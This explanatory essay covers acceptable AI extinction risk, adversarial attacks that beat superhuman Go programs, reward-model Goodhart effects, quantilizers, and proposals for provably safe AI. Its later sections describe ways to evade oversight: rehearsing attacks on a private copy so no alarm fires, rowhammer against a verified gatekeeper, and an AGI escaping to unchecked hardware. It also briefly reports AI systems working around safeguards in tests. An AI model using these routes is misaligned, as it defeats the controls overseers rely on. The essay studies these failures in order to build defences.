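The second kind of person would not risk more than a 1 in 7 chance of extinction even for unlimited wealth, because going from 6 to 7 can't make up for a larger risk. The first kind would accept any risk short of certain extinction for enough wealth. Economists use both kinds of formula, and which one fits better at 55 times today's consumption is largely guesswork.

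Jones also considers AI that improves medicine. The prospect of a longer life raises the acceptable risk considerably, even for people who care little about extra wealth, because they would be risking years of life to gain years of life. Someone who wants only to maximise their expected remaining years should accept up to a 50% chance of death if surviving would double the years they have left.

Bostrom takes this reasoning furthest in a 2026 paper, Optimal Timing for Superintelligence. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone now alive will die without a great medical advance. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they might live for about 1,400 years. If we count only the expected years of people who already exist, building it is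 worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Even when the risk is 97%, Bostrom's argument can favor waiting if a delay would lower it. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk is now 20%, a one-year delay is worthwhile for existing people if it brings the risk below about 19.4%. The survivors' better odds would then outweigh the deaths during the delay. Bostrom finds that the best strategy is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because safety research may be most productive at that stage.

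### Where the answers diverge

In his 2026 argument, Bostrom deliberately takes the viewpoint of people now alive. In 2003 he argued that if we count all the people who could ever live, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two arguments are consistent because they assume different values.

As a rough calculation, suppose that getting superintelligence a year earlier would save the 60 million people who die in a year. Someone who counts only existing people, as in the example above, should accept about 0.6 percentage points of extra extinction risk in return. But someone who counts Kent's 10<sup>17</sup> future lives equally should accept no more than 60 million divided by 10<sup>17</sup>, or 6 in 10 billion, which is ten million times less.

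Future generations matter much less to the question of whether to build superintelligence at all than to the question of when. In Jones's simple model, the survivors' descendants would be richer too, so counting them multiplies the gains and the losses by the same number and leaves the best stopping time unchanged. They matter so much to timing because they would lose almost nothing from a delay compared with what they would lose from extinction, which is everything.

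Each of these calculations allows some risk above zero. As long as extinction is finitely bad and the benefit is worth something, some risk is small enough to accept, even if it is only 10<sup>-22</sup>. Treating extinction as an infinite loss would reduce the acceptable risk to zero, but that has the problem already seen with Pascal's wager.

The principle of consent could support a stricter rule, that nobody may impose any risk of extinction on people who have not agreed to it. Taken literally, this rule would also have forbidden RHIC. Patients with fatal diseases could also object that they never consented to go without a cure. The rule is more plausible if it covers only substantial risks, but then it needs a threshold for what counts as substantial.

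The size of the loss alone therefore can't justify Yampolskiy's no-partial-safety premise. The premise needs an absolute rule about extinction, and because every safety argument might be flawed, no developer could ever show that a system complied, so in practice the rule bans superintelligence. Many people with less absolute values would support the same ban today. Carlsmith's original estimate of a 5% risk by 2070 is about 100,000 times what Russell's limit would allow over those years. Russell's limit and a demand for zero risk would lead to different decisions only if developers could make AI vastly safer than Carlsmith expected.

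## Superhuman Go programs: how an adversary finds rare failures

A developer who accepts a limit on risk still has to show that a system stays within it. Showing that the system is safe on average may not be enough if it faces an *optimizing adversary*, a person or AI that searches for situations where a safeguard fails.

Programs that play the board game Go show how much average-case and worst-case performance can differ. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reviews a match in which Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone head start and extra time against KataGo, because people can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. Yet an earlier version of KataGo lost 97% of its games to an opponent that most amateurs can beat.

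### Training a program to beat one opponent

KataGo learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the suggested moves. Researchers measure how much it searches in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits. They then trained a second program to beat it:

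1. The attacker started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to the network but could not see the numbers inside.
3. Its first opponents were early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won more than half of its games (later, three quarters), the researchers moved it on to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search, up to 131,072 visits.

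The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the attacker was then ahead under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained with. It won 99.9% of its games, though only against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could pass only when passing would not change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. (The patch also created a new weakness, because KataGo now had to move in some positions where any move loses stones.)

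Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced a new attacker that exploits a different flaw. It builds a small group of stones and lures KataGo into forming a ring around them. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

At 4,096 search visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the unpatched version lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. More search reduced the losses, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about one million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

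Wang and colleagues also tried simple strategies, such as playing random legal moves or moves near the edge of the board. None worked well once KataGo had even four visits. Many players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either flaw before.

### An attacker that loses to beginners

The attacker beat KataGo despite being a weaker Go player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat the attacker. Adam Gleave, another member of the team, told Scientific American that such attackers are "still pretty weak".

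Once the attacker had found the trick, people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based bot on the server. Pelrine also won with it after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. By comparison, the world's best player needed a two-stone head start when playing ordinary Go four years later.

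The same attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat those programs.

### Three defences

Go should be an easy place to build a robust system. The programs are far better than people, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and a beginner can learn to avoid the ring trick. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

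The first defence was already in use. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with rings in them. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran a nine-round arms race, in which they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so it might miss a large ring, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

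| Defence | New attack | Visits per move for the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | ring, by an attacker from outside the race | 512 | 81% |
| The same | the same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
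| The same | ring, by the last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. At 4,096 visits the attacker from outside the arms race won only 4% of its games, while the original attacker had won 97% against an undefended KataGo. But every defended program still lost often to at least one new attacker. Training the attacker that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim.

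Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size, position or group of stones inside. In a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, the researchers' summary of this work, KataGo's developer explains that there are an enormous number of different ring situations, which rarely come up when KataGo plays itself. KataGo therefore has too few examples to learn them well, and what it learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over. Each attacker more or less arbitrarily finds and exploits one or two of the remaining flaws without discovering the others.

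The "gift" attack depends on an even more obscure detail, Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position. Which version of the rule is used almost never affects the best move, but it does in one particular arrangement of stones. KataGo gives away two stones in that arrangement because its network does not account for the rule there.

Defending against a fixed attack is much easier. In the arms race, KataGo quickly learned to beat each existing attacker more than 95% of the time, and training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues see some hope in this that a program trained against a large enough collection of attacks might become fully robust.

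Later work hasn't shown that anyone has managed this. Ju, Wu and colleagues reported in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers cut the attack's probability of success from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had recorded, so the attacker could not adapt to the new network. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several training methods in a two-player game, including some that train against a population of opponents, an approach Tseng and colleagues had suggested as a possible remedy. Most of these methods made the players harder to exploit than a player trained on its own, but a specially trained opponent still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

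### One situation in a million

Suppose that a system fails in one situation in a million. Somebody who picks *n* situations at random finds at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>*n*</sup>

If one random draw has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a failure, 1,000 draws have only about a 0.1% chance. The chance rises to about 63% for a million draws and 99% for 4.6 million, so a program that makes a million draws a day will probably find a failure within a day.

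Guided search may need far fewer attempts. A combination lock with six dials of ten digits has a million settings. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a burglar may have to try them all. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the burglar can set one dial at a time and needs at most 60 tries.

Adding a seventh dial makes a random guess ten times less likely to succeed. A burglar without clicks then needs up to ten million tries, but one guided by clicks needs only up to ten more than before. Similarly, cutting the average failure rate to a tenth may barely hinder someone whose search gets good feedback.

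The Go attacker got useful feedback even from games it lost, because it trained to predict details such as who would control each point on the board. It also started with weak opponents that it could sometimes beat. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared targeted and random attacks on AI players of small poker-like games. An adversary removed some of the player's legal actions, either at random or where this would do the most harm. The targeted attack was 2.2 times as effective as the random one in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times as effective in a related game with 5,531. Both games are tiny, but the targeted attack had a greater advantage in the larger one.

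Someone who can read the system's code may not need to search for failures, like a programmer who writes a program to defeat a particular checker.

An average failure rate provides some worst-case protection if the adversary has limited power to select inputs. With *n* random draws, the chance of finding a failure is at most *n* times the failure rate. If the failure rate is one in a million, that chance is at most one in 10,000 for 100 draws, but for a million draws the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. The bound also doesn't apply to an adversary who uses feedback from each attempt to choose the next, because those attempts aren't random draws.

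### Optimizing an imperfect measure

Search can find failures even when nobody is looking for them. Suppose an AI generates many plans, scores each one, and carries out the highest-scoring one. If the score is an imperfect measure of what people want, the winning plan may be very good or badly overrated.

Which of these is more likely depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as with height, where nobody is ten times as tall as average. It is heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly, as with wealth, where some people are many thousands of times as rich as average.

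Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the light-tailed case, the errors follow the same bell curve, and on average half of the highest-scoring plan's score is true value. In the heavy-tailed case, a share 1/*x*<sup>2</sup> of plans have an error above *x*, for any *x* of at least 1. Among a million plans, the largest error is then typically around 1,000 and exceeds the second largest by hundreds, while nearly all the true values lie between −5 and 5. The plan with the largest error therefore almost always scores highest, whatever its true value.

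| Number of plans compared | Average true value of the winner, light-tailed errors | Average true value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | about 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | about 0.003 |

More selection keeps producing better plans if the errors are light-tailed. If they are heavy-tailed, a little selection helps, but a lot of selection yields a plan no better than a random one, even though its score is enormous.

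*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a language model to produce outputs that score highly with a reward model, which learned from people's judgements and so makes errors. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to each output.

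The penalty often doesn't help if the errors are heavy-tailed. Raising the probability of a rare set of outputs from *q* to a larger value *p* produces a KL divergence of roughly *p* × ln(*p*/*q*). Under the 1/*x*<sup>2</sup> rule, outputs with an error above a million originally have a probability of one in a trillion. If training raises this to one in 1,000, the average score rises by more than 1,000 with no improvement in the outputs' true value. The divergence is only about 0.02, so the penalty is tiny.

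Now suppose the errors are light-tailed, and the share of outputs with an error above *x* is e<sup>−*x*</sup>. Outputs with an error above a million are then so rare that giving them a probability of one in 1,000 produces a divergence of about 1,000, which a penalty can easily prevent. Kwa and colleagues show that with light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty lets the best models achieve arbitrarily high true value.

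"Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing useful, not that anyone dies. If the errors are independent, the overrated plans are no worse than average. Heavy tails become ruinous if the overrated plans also tend to be harmful, for example because the measure leaves out the damage they do. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

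Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of reward models available in 2024 were consistent with light tails. They warn that later sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world applications. The danger they describe therefore depends on which measure of reward is used, and developers can test for it before they optimize hard.

### Limiting selection with a quantilizer

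Developers could also limit how hard the AI optimizes. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an AI called a quantilizer, which works like this:

1. Start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions that competent people would take in the same job, each with its usual probability.
2. Rank the actions by the imperfect measure.
3. Keep the top fraction *q* of the distribution, for example the best 1%.
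4. Choose at random from that fraction, in proportion to the usual probabilities.

The probabilities of the remaining actions originally added up to *q*, so the quantilizer has to divide each of them by *q* to make them add up to 1. The probabilities of all other actions fall to zero. For every action, therefore:

new probability ≤ usual probability ÷ *q*

If we multiply both sides by the harm that the action would do and add up all the actions, we get the quantilizer's bound:

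expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

Suppose trusted people would cause a disaster one time in a million. With *q* = 0.01, the risk is at most 100 times as high, or one in 10,000. It reaches that level only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%, as would happen if the measure overrated all of them.

| Top fraction *q* | Greatest possible risk if the base risk is one in a million |
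|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the trusted people) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 1 (the bound is empty) |

The bound is uninformative when *q* is no larger than the base risk. It then permits a probability of 1, because the whole selected fraction could consist of disasters.

The bound holds for any measure, even one an enemy designed, and nobody needs to know which actions are disastrous. It uses a fact about how trusted people act on average to limit the harm a bad measure can do in the worst case, which is a form of sufficient control. Picking the best of *n* random actions has a similar bound, because an action can be picked only if it is among the *n*. The expected harm from the best of 100 is at most 100 times that of a single random action.

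The calculation covers only one choice. Suppose a disaster takes three steps in a row, and trusted people take each step with a probability of 1 in 100, so the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses afresh at each step with *q* = 0.01 could make every step certain. Its bound for the sequence is 100 × 100 × 100 times the base risk, which is a probability of 1 and so guarantees nothing. If the AI chooses a complete plan at the start, the factor stays at 100, but the AI then has to follow instructions it settled on before seeing what happened.

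The proof also requires that harm is never negative. Suppose half of people's usual actions cause some pollution and the other half clean up the same amount, so the average harm is zero. The bound, 1/*q* times the average harm, would then also be zero, but a quantilizer might choose only from the polluting half and cause damage.

The greatest difficulty is finding a suitable trusted distribution. A quantilizer can do somewhat better than the people whose actions it samples. If *q* is 0.01 and the measure is good, it does about as well as they do on their best day in 100. But if a task needs an idea that they would have only once in a million attempts, *q* has to be about one in a million for the quantilizer to choose it reliably, and the bound is then too loose to be useful. Quantilizers are therefore more promising for improving on ordinary work than for the feats people want a superintelligence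 to perform.

### What the search argument assumes

Hunt's prediction that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its safeguards is more plausible given the Go results. A program can be far better at Go than any human and still have holes, and an attacker can find one without being good at the game. But inferring that a failure will happen from the fact that one exists requires three further assumptions.

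First, something has to search for the failure, either on purpose or by optimizing a measure that rewards the failure. KataGo's ordinary opponents didn't do this, and the flaws went unused for years. A misaligned AI might do it. Current AI systems have sometimes worked around safeguards in tests, though this doesn't show how thoroughly a future system would search. Searching also takes computing power, so Tseng and colleagues use the amount needed to train a successful attacker as one measure of robustness. A developer who claims sufficient control could do the same and state how much search the safeguard should withstand.

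Second, the searcher has to be able to reach the failure. The original ring attack won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, because the attacker did not form its rings on smaller ones. Similarly, an AI with no access to a stock exchange can't crash the market by placing orders, even if it would do so given access. But limited reach may not be complete protection. The vision transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 by 11 board, so another attacker might find a way to use the flaw there.

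The third assumption is that nobody corrects the system between attempts. Wang and colleagues attacked a frozen version of KataGo. After KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a later version playing with 32 visits. Bringing the attacker's win rate back up to 47% at 4,096 visits took additional computing power equal to more than half the original amount. Developers can keep repairing a system this way when its failures are minor, but if one successful attempt would mean extinction, they have to learn from attempts that fail.

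Catching failed attempts can help a great deal. Suppose that each random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting somebody who stops the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being stopped is about

0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.01) ≈ 1 in 10,000

Without the alarm, an attacker who could keep trying would eventually succeed. But the alarm works only if the attacker has to practise on the real system. The Go attacker trained against a private copy, where a million games would not have set off an alarm.

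## Provably safe AI: what its proponents promise and whether the proofs rule it out

A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a system has no failures for an attacker to find. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) therefore propose to protect humanity from superintelligence with machines that run only programs proved to be safe. Their proposal comes closer than any other to promising a perfect guarantee.

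### Hardware that refuses unproven code

The proposal has three steps:

1. Powerful neural networks discover useful algorithms and knowledge. Nobody deploys the networks themselves, because their inner workings are too messy to verify.
2. AI turns what the networks have learned into ordinary software, and writes a proof that the software meets a specification that people have approved.
3. Computer chips, drones, DNA synthesisers and other powerful machines check the proof and refuse to run any program that lacks a valid one.

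The second step is proof-carrying code, the method researchers have tried for Linux extensions. Even an untrusted AI could write the software, because people would have to understand only the specification and the proof-checker. The checker can be short; Tegmark and Omohundro point to one for ordinary mathematics that has only 300 lines.

Proponents of provably safe AI imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan would fail at every stage. Simpler rules could make chips stop working after a fixed date, outside a permitted area, or when a regulator stops sending them cryptographic tokens.

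Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that however intelligent an AI is, it "can't do what is provably impossible". In a talk that year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he meant harm being "impossible according to the laws of physics".

The paper's title calls this approach the only path to controllable AGI, but the claim in the abstract is narrower, that it is the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. The narrower claim is nearly true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee. Supporting the title's broader claim requires a reason to think that control without a guarantee will fail. The reason Tegmark and Omohundro give, like Hunt's, is a prediction: if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find the vulnerabilities and exploit them.

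### A guarantee relative to a model

In 2024 a larger group, including Tegmark and Omohundro, described a broader family of proposals. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, say that a guarantee needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which shows how far the AI meets the specification in that model. They rank the ways to build each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

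| | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in all possible worlds |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: a tool that keeps inventing new tests to make the system fail | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

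The top level for world models offers a perfect guarantee only for rules about the AI's own outputs, such as "never print more than ten characters," which can hold in all possible worlds. A rule like "never hurt anyone" can't hold in all of them, because in some possible world printing the number 4 sets off a bomb.

Dalrymple and colleagues want verifiers of at least level 8, but even levels 9 and 10 allow the proven probability of failure to be above zero. A guarantee that a power grid has at most a 1% chance of overloading this year would qualify. Such a guarantee provides sufficient control if 1% is acceptable and the model is right.

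They also allow for errors in the model. Suppose someone has proved that an AI will meet its specification for *n* steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The AI will then meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps, even though the proof itself contains no probabilities.

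### Two motors and a platform

Current methods can prove, for example, that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at the same time, according to a commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 critique by Andrew Dickson.

Suppose a heavy platform has a motor at each end and will tip over if one motor raises its end while the other lowers its own. An untrusted AI sends commands to the motors, and a small program either passes them on or blocks them.

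*Specification.* For each motor, the program stores 1 for up, −1 for down and 0 for off. The product of the two numbers must never be −1.

*Program.* When the AI requests a new number for one motor, the program multiplies that number by the other motor's current number. If the result is −1, the program rejects the request. Otherwise it stores the new number and switches the motor accordingly.

*Proof.* Both numbers start at 0, so their product is 0. Now suppose the product is not −1 before some command. If the program rejects the command, nothing changes. If it executes the command, the new product is the one it has just calculated, which is not −1. The product is therefore never −1, however many commands arrive.

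A proof-checker can confirm each of these steps, and the result covers every sequence of commands that a superintelligence could send, but the platform can still tip over. Suppose the AI starts motor 1 upwards, switches it off, and a tenth of a second later starts motor 2 downwards. The stored numbers are now 0 and −1, which the specification allows, but motor 1 is still turning.

The proof is correct, but it is about two numbers in a computer's memory. It applies to the platform only if each motor always does what its number specifies, and motors do not always do that.

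An engineer can fix this by weakening the world model's assumption: a motor turns in a given direction only if its number has indicated that direction within the last second. The program must also refuse a command if the other motor's number has indicated the opposite direction within the last second. The motors could then turn in opposite directions only if both numbers had indicated those directions within the last second, but the program would have refused the later command.

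The new proof covers the real platform if the assumption about stopping times is true. No proof-checker can establish that, so the engineer has to measure how long the motors take to stop, leave a margin, and consider whether a heavier load or a worn brake could use up that margin.

The stored numbers are also physical, so a program can change them without writing to them directly. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the "rowhammer" attack, in which a program rapidly changes two memory cells and disturbs the cell between them, which it has no permission to change. An AI on the same computer might alter a motor's number this way without sending a command. Running the small program on a separate chip would block this particular attack.

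### Whether the theorems apply

Undecidability doesn't rule out the proposed hardware, because the hardware rejects any program without a valid proof, even if the program is safe. This makes it a sound verifier but not a complete one. In a reply to Dickson, Omohundro wrote that "we don't need to verify general software", because designers can choose systems they can verify.

Yampolskiy goes further than the theorems when he writes that even if someone could build a safe system, "proving it as such would still be impossible". The motor program is a counterexample, at least for safety relative to a model. He also quotes a more careful doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Goertzel's objection concerns the world model and doesn't depend on the halting problem.

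Tegmark and Omohundro also overreach when they infer that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated. They base this on the finite number of states in real computers and on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every mathematical structure satisfying some axioms can be proved from those axioms.

For a single finite computer with a precise specification, they are right, and we don't need Gödel's theorem to show it. Listing all the states the computer can reach, as the engineer did with the lift, would either find a violation or prove that there is none. But for a large system the list is far too long to write, and a safe system may have no shorter proof, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that a flaw exists.

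For programs with unlimited memory, even the argument in principle fails. Pérez-Acle's program that searches for a certificate of its own safety is safe, but this can't be proved from the rules it searches. The completeness theorem doesn't supply a proof because the axioms also allow structures other than the ordinary whole numbers, and in some of these the statement that the program is safe is false.

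A further claim, that no AGI can prove a falsehood, depends on the axioms being consistent and the checker having no bugs. Few mathematicians worry that the standard axioms are inconsistent, although Gödel also showed that those axioms can't prove their own consistency. Bugs like those in the Linux proof-checker are a more practical concern, and an AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted may learn to look for them. A checker of only 300 lines leaves little room for such bugs.

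### Rewriting the program, or leaving the hardware

Self-modification has a limited effect on Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, because their hardware will run a new version of a program only if it comes with its own proof. Other proven rules restrict who may change the specifications.

If an AI learns by adjusting stored numbers, its behaviour can change while its code stays the same. The original proof must therefore cover every value those numbers could take, or the hardware must treat each adjustment as a new program.

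The scheme offers no protection against an AI on hardware that doesn't check proofs. One commenter told Omohundro that an AGI trying to take over could set up its own factories underground or off the planet. Omohundro agreed that AGIs hiding themselves was a "potentially huge" problem. He said that his designs for lasting peace require all AIs to operate under one proven infrastructure, and that the period before it exists is the riskiest. The guarantee therefore depends on finding every powerful computer in the world, as well as on the proofs.

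### Viruses, minds and other people's servers

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives reasons for doubt that would remain even if every program had a proof. Engineers verified that software bugs would not cause the Perseverance lander to fail on its way to the surface of Mars in 2021, but their verification did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the risk from about 50% to 40%.

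Biology is harder to model than a spacecraft. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and for an AI that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson replies that to predict precisely how a new virus affects people, we would have to simulate a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. When Google's scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

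Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that an imprecise model can still be useful as long as it is a "sound overapproximation", which includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. The one-second allowance for the motors is an example. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could let the virus into a human cell, which requires a model of only a tiny patch of cell membrane. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. This check trades completeness for soundness, since it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

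Even this smaller model is hard to make sound. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls such modelling wildly beyond the state of the art and says that nobody knows what about 40% of RNA does. The specification is also narrow. A DNA sequence that passes the cell-entry check could still encode a poison or, as Dickson mentions, do harm if someone inserted it directly into human cells. Engineers can add a check for each known danger, but they cannot prove that the list of dangers is complete.

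People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues would let the model include a range of possible human behaviour and require the AI to be safe for all of it. That works for a robot that has to avoid people who might walk in any direction, but it is hard to apply to persuasion. If the model allows any reaction to a message, no message is safe, and if it allows only some reactions, it may leave out the ones a manipulative AI would exploit. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann had already conceded that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, and recommends it for systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

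Some harms are hard to specify even when everything involved is software. The commenter who gave the motor example also imagines a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. A programmer can prove that a program does what its owner wants, but proving that it breaks nothing else would require knowing every way that other systems can fail.

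### Tampering, monitoring and cost

A buyer also needs to know that the machine they receive matches the one described in the proof. Dickson points out that it could contain a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor, and that ruling this out would require continuous physical inspection. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that buyers must then be able to trust the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would fit machines with sensors that detect tampering and erase the secret keys, and they hope for proofs that the sensors would detect "every physically possible attack". Such a proof would need a complete list of attacks, and a designer who didn't know about rowhammer would have omitted it.

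Because the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler, trusted backup if the world stops matching the model. Another comment on Ammann's reply is that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if we really had a guarantee. That is true of a perfect guarantee about the world, but monitoring is useful when the guarantee covers only a model. On the platform, a sensor that cut the power whenever the motors turned in opposite directions could have caught the mistake in the first design.

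The backup helps with another of Dickson's complaints, that any guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the AI's next step or two. For example, a self-driving car may accelerate only if it could still brake in time afterwards. Repeating the check at every step can protect a long journey, provided the brakes work and the model includes everything on the road.

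Dickson believes that advocates of guaranteed safe AI mostly want a 0% failure rate in the physical world. This is a fair reading of Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest passages, but Ammann says that the broader approach does not promise "100% safety".

Cost is a problem for both versions. Hatfield-Dodds argues that developers who used only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be unable to compete. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the cost is paid only once, because later systems can reuse specifications and verification methods. Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, in a world economy of $105 trillion. But a government that paid its share would still be exposed to AI from countries that didn't pay theirs.

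### The British programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been putting the idea into practice since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for this purpose. David Dalrymple, then the director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the training to developing open-source tools for modelling and proof.

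The second change is political. Ammann, now the director, wrote in the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now tries to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, including software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

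This is a much smaller promise than a gatekeeper for all powerful AI, but there is better evidence that it can be kept. In an earlier American military programme, HACMS, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall could close off one route to catastrophe without a proof that the AI on the other side is safe.

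### What AI-written proofs have changed

Human labour used to be the obvious obstacle. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that verifying a small operating system by hand took a "gargantuan effort". They expected AI to take over this work, and it has made rapid progress. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that AI's success rate at proving that an existing program meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded in 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra produced its computer-checked proof of a weakened Goldbach conjecture.

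A success rate of 27% would be alarming for a safety test, but here the checker throws away the failures, so they cost time and not safety. If each attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, ten attempts would produce a valid proof 96% of the time. (Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are simply too hard for a given model.)

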